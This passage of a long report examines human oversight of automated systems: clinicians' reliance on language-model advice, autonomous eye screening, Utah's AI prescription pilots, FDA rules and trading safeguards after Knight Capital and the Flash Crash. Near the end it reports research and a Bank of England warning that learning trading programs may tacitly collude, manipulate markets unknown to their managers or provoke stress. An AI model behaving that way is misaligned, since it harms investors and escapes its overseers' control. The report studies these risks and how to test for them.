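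A randomized trial by Everett and colleagues compared showing doctors a language model's opinion before and after they gave their own. In the version released in 2025, doctors who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85% accuracy, those who gave their own first averaged 82%, and those without the model averaged 75%. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that doctors working with the model again did no better than the model alone. The model's advice was mostly good, so the trial gives little evidence about which order is safer when the advice is bad.

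Whichever order a hospital chooses, it should probably not give the model the doctor's first opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that clinician input can move a model's advice in either direction. If the doctor's opinion is wrong and the model repeats it, the agreement will seem to confirm the mistake.

A second remedy is to show how confident the machine is. Decentrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial by the Lahore University of Management Sciences in which doctors see the model's general accuracy, then a colour indicating its confidence in the particular case. Such a display can direct attention to doubtful cases, but only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A confident error would get a reassuring colour and even less scrutiny than before.

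Explanations can also fail to help clinicians catch a model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of sudden breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and by 9.1 points when the predictions came with images highlighting the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The difference between the two drops could easily be chance. Some images highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, and many clinicians still followed the advice.

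Hospitals could also plant known errors among the cases that doctors review. Airport security similarly inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage. The evidence that planted errors make people more careful with automated advice comes mainly from laboratories. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated plant with a diagnostic aid. Students who saw the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

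Planting errors is worth doing even if it doesn't change the reviewers' behaviour, because it directly measures how often they catch mistakes. If doctors catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the hospital knows that its review stops roughly 60% of errors like those, with a margin of about 14 points either way. Few hospitals could give such a figure now. The planted cases have to look real, and somebody must remove them before they affect a patient.

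The last remedy is to spend reviewers' time where it is most useful. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening in about 106,000 women, whose results Hernström and colleagues published in 2025. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is normal. In the other, software first rated the risk, then one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read the riskiest. The second group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with almost no increase in false alarms. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports lighter review of low-risk cases but not eliminating review.

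### Screening for eye disease without a reviewer

Regulators have let companies remove the human reviewer for some tasks. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if untreated. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office for it. The system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, and no doctor interprets the photographs first. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it in April 2018.

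*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) describes the test that led to this decision. Staff with no background in eye imaging took the photographs at ten clinics, and a specialist reading centre separately diagnosed the same patients from more detailed images. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease (its *sensitivity*) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest (its *specificity*).

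Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people with diabetes and 10% of them have more than mild retinopathy.

| Result | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to a specialist | 872 | 837 | 1,709 |
| Told to return in a year | 128 | 8,163 | 8,291 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **9,000** | **10,000** |

The software misses 128 cases and raises 837 false alarms, so only about half of the patients it refers have the disease. If 20% of the patients had the disease, the same software would miss 256 cases and raise 744 false alarms, and 70% of its referrals would be correct. To judge a referral, a clinic therefore needs to know how common the disease is among its own patients, as well as the software's sensitivity and specificity.

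Specialists examine everyone the software refers, so they soon find the false alarms, though each one means an unnecessary appointment. Nobody examines the patients it clears, including the 128 who have the disease. To find them, a reviewer would have to go through all 8,291 cleared patients, of whom one in 65 has the disease, and would miss some as well because the work is so repetitive.

The main protection for those 128 is the next annual test. If the software's errors were independent from year to year, it would catch about 112 of them the second time and miss 16. But it may well miss the same patients again, because whatever made their disease hard to see could still be there.

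The argument for accepting these errors is that many people with diabetes don't get a yearly eye examination, and a test that detects 87% of the disease is much better than none. The argument is weaker where patients already see a good specialist every year. The task also suits a system at rest without a reviewer, because it has most of the features that make cars governable. Its operating domain is one disease in one type of photograph, and a referral is a safe state. In the trial, 3.9% of patients had photographs too poor to analyse, and a clinic can refer such patients too. Researchers can also count the errors if somebody re-examines patients the software has cleared.

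According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), US Medicare's administrators proposed a separate payment category for medical software in July 2026, which would include AI screening for diabetic retinopathy from 2027.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying to reduce human review for a much more open-ended task. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a doctor had already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the original list had 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes and depression. The software checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change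 a dose or renew a controlled substance.

The plan has three phases, each with less review than the one before. In the first, a doctor has to approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. The company planned this for the first 250 patients, but in October 2026 Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that doctors were still approving every renewal. Doctronic's software is therefore still an advisory system with a person in the loop, though headlines often describe it as prescribing by itself.

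TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results of the first five months as percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they work out like this:

- The software recommended renewal for 720. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 655 and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65.
- It passed 280 to a doctor. The doctors thought this was right for about 193 and too cautious for the other 87.

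If doctors had reviewed only the cases that the software passed to them, those 65 renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy. Few may have been dangerous. In an earlier update, the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that the company had rated the disagreements reported so far as minor to moderate risk at worst, and that it knew of no serious safety incident. But the 655 agreements don't prove that the software was right, because the doctors judged from the information it had gathered, and automation bias would make them agree more often. A blinded second review with the patient's full record would be much better evidence. In May 2026, the office's *Policy Memorandum* considered whether to make the pilot depend on access to patient records.

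Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot programme, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment. Its chairman, Alan Smith, said the drugs included blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops internal bleeding, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. He often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. The state refused because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, though it later removed some drugs from the list. That reason is reasonable for the first phase, but it can't justify the later phases, in which a doctor no longer reviews every renewal.

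On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a newer pilot that offers first-time prescriptions, rather than renewals, for mild to moderate acne. Its app chooses the prescription after analysing photographs of the patient's face. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says that doctors check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent, and for the next 400 in weekly batches afterwards. After that, they check a monthly sample of at least 10%. The pilot covers eight creams and gels, whose most common side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a mistake should usually do much less harm than wrongly renewing a blood thinner.

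Holland & Knight report that Nolla must reach 95% agreement with the doctors and miss no patient whom the rules bar from a drug before it can move to a phase with less review. Doctronic's 91% would not meet the first requirement. The second is less strict than it sounds. If the app wrongly passed 3% of patients, it would have about a 5% chance of making no such mistake in the first 100. Later, if it wrote 500 prescriptions in a month and one was dangerous, a 10% sample would have a one-in-ten chance of including it. A sample can show that general quality is slipping, but it is a poor way to catch rare and serious errors.

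### Where the FDA draws the line

American law treats some medical software as advice that a professional can check and the rest as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January 2026 that is not legally binding, explains how the agency reads the law. Software escapes regulation as a device only if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
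2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they needn't rely mainly on it.

The eye-screening software fails the first criterion because it analyses photographs. A program that lists approved chemotherapy drugs for an oncologist, as Watson did in a more ambitious form, can meet all four. To do so, it should identify the facts it used, the studies behind each suggestion and how well they fit the patient. In another FDA example, a program that ranks treatments for depression counts as a device because it doesn't provide the full studies, so the doctor can't check the ranking.

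Regulation also depends on how urgent the advice is. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can avoid regulation, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours is a device. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry can't review the basis for the advice and is more prone to automation bias. Its list of devices includes sepsis alarms, although hospitals used Epic's original sepsis model for years without FDA authorization. The National Law Review points out that the new guidance mostly moves urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, so an urgent tool may still count as a device.

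Software that advises patients directly is also a device, but Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission, and the agency said it had not authorized any AI chatbot.

The fourth criterion covers only whether a doctor is able to review the advice, and the experiments show that this is not enough. The radiologists in Dratsch's study had everything they needed to reject wrong suggestions but mostly accepted them. A program could meet the criterion by giving an oncologist every relevant study, even if the oncologist never opened one. Regulators can't easily watch how doctors use each product, so a hospital that buys unregulated software has to find out for itself how its doctors use it, either by planting errors or by comparing decisions made with and without the software.

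The 2026 guidance also relaxed one rule, which makes such tests more important. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers of such software no longer have to add poor options just to make a list. But a doctor who sees only one recommendation has to think of alternatives without the reminder a list provides.

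## Setting limits and automatic stops for high-speed trading

A trading program can place and cancel an order before anyone has time to read the price, so the people responsible for it have to decide beforehand what it may do and what will stop it. Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because its limits weren't connected to its software. Limits inside each firm would not have been enough in the Flash Crash of 2010, when many programs working as intended together drove prices down.

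### From a price change to a trade

Suppose a high-frequency market maker's program values a share at £10.00 and offers to buy at £9.99 and sell at £10.01. The steps below follow the account of the London Stock Exchange's computers in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022).

1. **Price feed.** The exchange publishes every change in its orders and trades. The program reads this feed and usually those of other markets too.
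2. **Quote.** The program works out what the share is worth and sends *limit orders*, each of which names a share, a quantity and the worst price it will accept. The exchange checks each message, puts all the messages in a single line and passes them to its matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. An order that waits there for a partner is a quote.
3. **Fill.** When somebody else's order meets the quote, the matching engine makes the trade and reports it to both sides. Better prices go first, and earlier orders go first among equal prices.
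4. **Cancellation.** When the share's value changes, the program withdraws its old quotes and sends new ones.

The market maker risks losing money at the last step. If good news makes the share worth £10.04, the offer to sell at £10.01 is out of date, and rival programs will try to buy at that price before the market maker can cancel. The matching engine handles one message at a time, so if a rival's order arrives before the cancellation, the market maker loses three pence on every share sold. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*, and traders call it sniping.

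Ordinary market data don't include the losers of these races, because a failed order never changes the list of quotes. Aquilina and his co-authors obtained the exchange's complete message record for 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. It held about 2.2 billion messages, including the exchange's replies to orders that arrived too late. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), though the median margin was 46 and the average 79. The fastest response by any trader to a message from the exchange took 29 microseconds.

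Aquilina and colleagues found that in about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange still lost because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. The races took up only 0.043 seconds of each share's trading day but accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in FTSE 100 shares.

These measurements are eleven years old, and technology has advanced since. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports gaps of a similar length between transactions on CME, the Chicago futures exchange. But CME's public data leave out failed attempts, so nobody can use them to tell which gaps came from races.

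### Why nobody can approve each order

In driving simulators, people needed an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the software. A program that reacts in 29 microseconds could react almost 94,000 times in that time. A supervisor might let the program cancel quotes by itself and review only the new ones, but each new price would be out of date by the time the supervisor approved it.

Exchanges could slow trading down instead. In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then trades them all at one price, so arriving a few microseconds early brings no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, and that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. That is a good argument for slowing trading to make prices fairer, but the delays would hardly help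 a human approver, because the usual proposals involve intervals of a fraction of a second and the American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by only 350 microseconds.

Longer intervals also have drawbacks. The Taiwan Stock Exchange used to hold auctions every 25 seconds, shortened the interval to 5 seconds between 2010 and 2014, and switched to continuous trading in 2020. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews research on the change. Shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices responded better to information, but fast traders took more of the gains and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Even the 25-second interval would have given a supervisor little time to judge hundreds of orders.

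People can still set limits beforehand, such as how much money a program may risk and when it must stop, but these protect a firm only if the software enforces them.

### Knight Capital's order router

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The software that failed, SMARS, was a high-speed order router. It took what Knight called a "parent" order from elsewhere in the firm and split it into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. It didn't forecast prices or decide what to buy. It followed fixed rules, so it was an automated system, but it could send orders without human approval.

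The fullest account is the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. The trouble had built up over nine years:

- **2003.** Knight stopped using a function of the router named Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
- **2005.** Engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. They didn't test Power Peg again, so nobody noticed that it would now go on sending child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.
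- **July 2012.** Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete the old code, so that the flag would start only the new function.
- **From 27 July 2012.** Knight installed the new code on its servers in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no rule that a second person must check the work, and nobody did.

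Orders for the new programme arrived on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth still had Power Peg, and the flag switched it on.

That server kept sending child orders for parent orders that the market had already filled. Over about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

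#### People who could see but not stop

Senior staff noticed the problem almost immediately. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed a large and growing position in an account that held trades the firm couldn't match to a customer's order. But PMON had no connection to the router and could not block an order. It sent no automatic alerts, and it didn't display the limits, so a viewer had to remember them. Its figures also lagged during heavy trading, so they were wrong when staff most needed them. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible.

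These people were nominally on the loop, but they had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Any order with the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too, which multiplied the errors.

Knight's team first responded to the fault by undoing the most recent change. That is often sensible with software faults, but it was wrong here because the faulty server was the one that had missed the change. If the team had first disconnected the router from the market, a wrong guess would only have delayed the repair.

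By the time the orders stopped, Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, so it owed shares it didn't have. The prices of 37 stocks had moved by more than 10%, and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in those stocks. As a result, some investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

#### What a connected limit would have saved

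Over 45 minutes, Knight made roughly 1,500 trades a second and lost an average of $170,000 a second, although it realised the loss only when it sold the shares.

Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion. If they had built up evenly, they would have grown by about $2.46 million a second and passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. Knight had set that limit but never linked it to the software that sent the orders.

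A $2 million limit might have been too low to enforce automatically, since trading on an ordinary busy morning could have exceeded it. The table shows what higher limits would have done, assuming the positions grew evenly and the loss was proportional to their size.

| Limit that blocks new orders | Time until it trips | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $200 million | 81 seconds | $14 million |
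| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| No working limit, as happened | – | $460 million |

Even a limit 500 times larger than the one Knight chose would have prevented about 85% of the loss. Firms often argue about the right number, but a rough limit that blocks orders is far more useful than a precise one that relies on somebody noticing a breach.

Knight could also have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. There were almost 19,000 trades on average for each customer order, which is plainly wrong at any share price.

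Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm added safeguards to that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders. In its compliance review, staff likewise listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

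### When every program follows its rules

Knight's failure came from one firm, which could have stopped it. On 6 May 2010 American markets fell and recovered within about half an hour, and investigators found no single broken program that had caused the crash. The official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), was written by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator. It begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000.

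- **2:32 p.m.** With markets already nervous about debt in Europe, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, and took no account of price or time.
- **2:32 to 2:45.** The program sold about 35,000 contracts. Long-term investors as a whole sold over 80,000 and bought only about 50,000. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the selling was 13 times its level in the same minutes of the three previous days.
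- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.
- **2:45:28.** Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buying orders remained, under 1% of the level that morning. CME's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed, and the price steadied and began to rise. The fund's program went on selling into the recovery until 2:51.

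The E-mini had almost regained its earlier price by 3:08. Meanwhile, many individual shares had fallen much further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, and a few well-known shares sold for a penny.

#### How safe limits added up to a crash

The fund's program kept to its 9% of trading volume, but volume can be heavy even when there are few buyers. The designers had presumably reasoned that a seller who takes a small share of the trading won't overwhelm the buyers. When the high-frequency firms passed 27,000 contracts around in 14 seconds, the 9% rule would have let the program sell about 2,400 more, though hardly anyone was buying to keep. The Los Angeles Times (2010) noted that the program had no price limit, so it kept selling as the price fell.

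The high-frequency firms also stayed within their limits. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every E-mini trade over four days, from more than 15,000 accounts. It identifies the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on 6 May or the three days before. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Small holdings are prudent for each firm, but investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other investors wanted to buy. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency accounts sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further.

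On 6 May, other programs spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares, a trade that normally keeps the two prices in line. Some firms' software detected abnormal prices and stopped trading, which protected those firms but also removed buyers.

Tighter limits at each firm might well have made the crash worse. If the 16 accounts could have held only 2,000 contracts in total, they would have had to stop buying, or start selling, sooner. So a supervisor who checks one firm at a time can approve every program and still miss the danger they pose together.

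#### What five seconds did

CME's safeguard dealt with *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level, starting a cascade. If a cascade would have taken the E-mini outside a preset range of six index points in either direction, the exchange's computers stopped all trades. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. After five seconds, an auction set a single new price and normal trading resumed.

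The five-second pause was barely long enough for a person to understand the screen, but it was more than 170,000 times as long as the fastest reaction in the London data. During the pause, buyers could add orders without the price moving away from them, and the high-frequency firms produced no new volume for the fund's program to count. Selling pressure eased and buying interest grew.

IFM (2011) notes that the pause came exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. That timing is good evidence that the pause helped, though we can't rule out from one event that the price would have recovered anyway. The pause also applied only to the futures, and many shares kept falling after it ended.

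#### The argument over causes

In the regulators' account, the fund's large sale set off the crash in a market that was already short of buyers. The two commissions expressed no view on their staff's findings. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

The role of high-frequency traders is harder to settle. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. In the version published in 2017, they emphasised that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Both can be true, because on ordinary days these firms tended to buy just before a price rose and sell just before it fell. A program that keeps doing this in a crash adds to the selling without changing its behaviour.

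This research isn't independent of the official report, because the regulators based part of their E-mini account on an early version of the paper and several of its authors had worked for the CFTC. Others dispute parts of the account. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade at once, so it could not have driven the price down directly. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which do trade at once. They suspected that the usual link between the E-mini's price and that of a matching fund had broken down.

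In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from home in London, with manipulating the E-mini. He had placed large sell orders that he planned to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He later pleaded guilty to fraud. The CFTC held him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between sellers and buyers. But Sarao had used such tactics since 2009 without causing a similar crash, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

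The best-supported explanation is that a large sale in a thin market started the crash, and many programs then made it worse by operating normally. Finding the trigger matters less to people designing safeguards than to a prosecutor, because the next crash will probably start some other way.

### Five layers of control

No single control would have dealt with both failures. The table lists the main controls in the sequence in which they would apply to a bad order.

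| Layer | Who runs it | What it stops | Knight, 2012 | Flash Crash, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade checks | The trading firm or its broker | Orders that are too large, badly priced or duplicated | Could have caught the repeated orders | A price limit would have interrupted the fund's program |
| Firm-wide caps | The firm or its broker | New orders once total risk passes a set sum | Would have tripped within seconds or minutes | Little use, since firms were within their limits |
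| Kill switch | The firm, its broker or the exchange | Everything one program or firm is sending | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect | Nobody had an obvious program to switch off |
| Exchange price bands | The exchange | Trades too far from the recent price | Could have limited the damage in the worst-hit shares | CME's related safeguard paused the E-mini |
| Market-wide halt | All exchanges together | All share trading after a very large fall | No use, since Knight's purchases and sales largely offset each other | The Dow Jones index fell about 9%, short of the 10% then required |

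The first three layers concern one firm's orders, and the last two concern the market's prices. A firm can't replace the exchange's layers by being careful, because it doesn't know what other firms' programs are about to do. An exchange can't easily replace the firm's layers either, because $200 million of purchases may look like ordinary business for a large broker, while the broker knows that its customers asked for $200,000.

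American exchanges rebuilt the last two layers after the Flash Crash. For the largest companies, the price band is normally 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If trading doesn't return inside the band within 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, early in the pandemic.

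#### The American and European rules

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, covers the first two layers. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders above a preset capital limit, orders with the wrong price or size, and duplicates. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

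Knight had been subject to the rule for about a year when its router failed. The certificate its chief executive signed in March 2012 confirmed only that the firm had "processes" for complying, a drafting error he didn't notice. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. Knight lost $460 million from the failure itself, so a firm's own losses are probably a stronger incentive than the fine. But those losses come too late to help the investors who traded at distorted prices.

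The European Union's standard, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (known in the industry as RTS 6), took effect in January 2018 and is more specific. A firm that trades by algorithm must set price limits, a maximum value and volume for each order, and a maximum number of messages. It must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange at once. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also test its algorithms away from the live market.

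RTS 6 also requires a trading system to shut itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This limit closely fits Knight's failure. If the router had stopped after 100 trades for each customer order, it would have made at most 21,200 trades on the 212 orders. At its average speed, it would have reached that total in about 14 seconds.

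The five-second alert is useful for problems that develop slowly, but it can't replace a block. In five seconds, Knight's router made about 7,400 trades and added about $12 million to the firm's positions, before anyone could have started reading an alert.

### A trader who overrode the warnings

Automatic limits also fail when a person can dismiss them. On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but he typed that figure into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value, and created a basket worth $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority described the error when they fined the bank a total of £61.6 million in May 2024.

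Citigroup's software displayed 711 warning messages in a pop-up window, but only the first 18 lines were visible. The trader could dismiss the window without scrolling through the rest, and he did. Other controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, but the remaining $189 billion passed to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions during the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and several European share indexes dropped sharply for a few minutes.

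A *soft* block warns the user but lets them submit the order anyway, while a *hard* block rejects it. Traders need some soft blocks, because unusual orders are often correct and a firm that rejects them will let down its customers. But a person who sees hundreds of harmless warnings will learn to click past them, much as hospital staff stop responding to false alarms. Citigroup had no hard block on the total value of a basket. A limit of $5.8 billion, a hundred times the intended order of $58 million, would still have rejected the entire mistaken order.

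RTS 6 allows overrides only in exceptional cases. Before a firm sends an order that its controls have blocked, its risk staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. A second person helps only if they look at the order afresh. At Citigroup, a colleague who saw "$444 billion" in large type would probably have caught the error faster than one who received the same 711 lines of warnings.

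### What a stop costs

When a kill switch halts a trading program and cancels its waiting orders, the firm still owns whatever the program has already bought. If Knight had disconnected its router after one minute, it would still have held roughly $150 million of unwanted positions, whose value would have kept changing while staff decided what to do with them.

A stop can add risk. A market maker that has just bought a company's shares may be about to sell futures to protect itself against a fall. If the switch cancels the futures order, the firm keeps the shares without the protection. A switch that automatically sells everything would avoid this, but it would sell large amounts regardless of price, which is how the Flash Crash began. It is usually better to block orders that add risk, allow orders that reduce existing positions and have a person decide how fast to sell. The firm should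 make that plan in advance and practise it.

A market maker that withdraws also harms other traders by leaving them fewer people to trade with. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds many shares, and traders keep its price in line with theirs by buying whichever is cheaper. This was difficult while trading in the fund or some of its shares was paused, and many funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The price bands prevented trades at a penny but also interfered with the trading that would have corrected the prices.

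A halt can also encourage the selling it is meant to calm. China introduced a market-wide halt on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell at once, and the two thresholds were so close that a small further fall after the pause would close the market. Shares were already falling for other reasons, but the design of the halt made panic more likely.

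These drawbacks are a reason to keep stops narrow, short and predictable, and to hold severe ones in reserve, but not to do without stops. A false alarm might lose a single firm a morning's profit, while Knight lost more than $460 million because it had no block in place.

### Programs that learn to trade

Every control described so far detects an order, a position or a price that is clearly wrong. A newer concern is software that harms other traders while orders, positions and prices all look normal. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have earned it the most. Nobody writes the program's trading rules, and its owner may not know what strategy it has found.

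One such strategy is *tacit collusion*, in which competitors keep prices favourable to themselves without agreeing to do so. Suppose two market makers share the trade in a stock, and each buys and resells 500,000 shares a day with a gap of 2 pence between its buying and selling prices. Each earns £10,000 a day before costs. If one narrows its gap to 1.5 pence, it might win all the business and earn £15,000 that day. But if its rival matches the new price the next morning, each will earn £7,500 a day from then on. Two days of matched prices cancel the £5,000 gain, and each day after that leaves the first firm £2,500 worse off than if it had kept the wider gap. A program that learns from its long-run profit may therefore learn to leave the gap wide, which makes every trade more expensive for investors.

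*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tests whether programs that trade on private information can collude. In its simulated market, several reinforcement-learning programs traded with no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate. They still earned more than they would have under competition, in two different ways.

When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned something close to a threat. Each limited its trading, but traded aggressively for a while if the price suggested that another had traded too aggressively. When there was more noise, the programs limited their trading because they had learned badly. A program that traded aggressively and had bad luck would rate that approach poorly and rarely test it again. If all the programs learn in the same way, they all make this mistake and profit from it. Prices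 in the simulated market also reflected less of the programs' information.

The second result is hard to address under the law, which usually depends on evidence of an agreement or at least of conduct that punishes a rival. These programs showed neither. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to real markets. The simulated programs used a simple learning method and had a very long time to practise against the same few opponents, while real firms use varied software, change it often and face new competitors. In the London data, six firms won 82% of the races, and tacit collusion is easier among a few firms than among many. But firms that spend heavily to gain a few microseconds on each other are plainly competing on speed, whether or not they compete on price.

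In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that AI trading programs might collude or manipulate a market without their managers intending it or knowing. It also said a program might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. Firms relying on similar models could also all sell at the same time, which would resemble the Flash Crash but with learned behaviour instead of fixed rules. The committee did not claim that such a program had already caused a crisis.

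None of the five layers would catch tacit collusion, because each order has a reasonable size and price, the firm makes steady profits, and the market stays calm. A firm can test for collusion before release by running several copies of a program against each other in a simulation and checking whether they settle on wider gaps than their costs justify. It can then add a program that undercuts them and see whether they retaliate. An exchange or regulator is better placed to look for collusion in the live market, because it can compare the gaps in shares where learning programs dominate with those in similar shares where they don't.

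Changing the market's rules may work better than inspecting every program. Aldridge cites a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders made random offers, restricted only from trading at a loss. The market still captured almost as much of the possible gain from trade as one with human traders. Aldridge concludes that this gain depends mostly on the market's design, and that design matters even more when nobody can see the objectives of the traders' software. The experiment is less reassuring about programs that learn, because they can adapt to a rule, unlike the random traders. An exchange that changes its rules to discourage collusion will need to check for it again after the programs have had time to adjust.

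## Deciding what a voice assistant or software agent may do without asking

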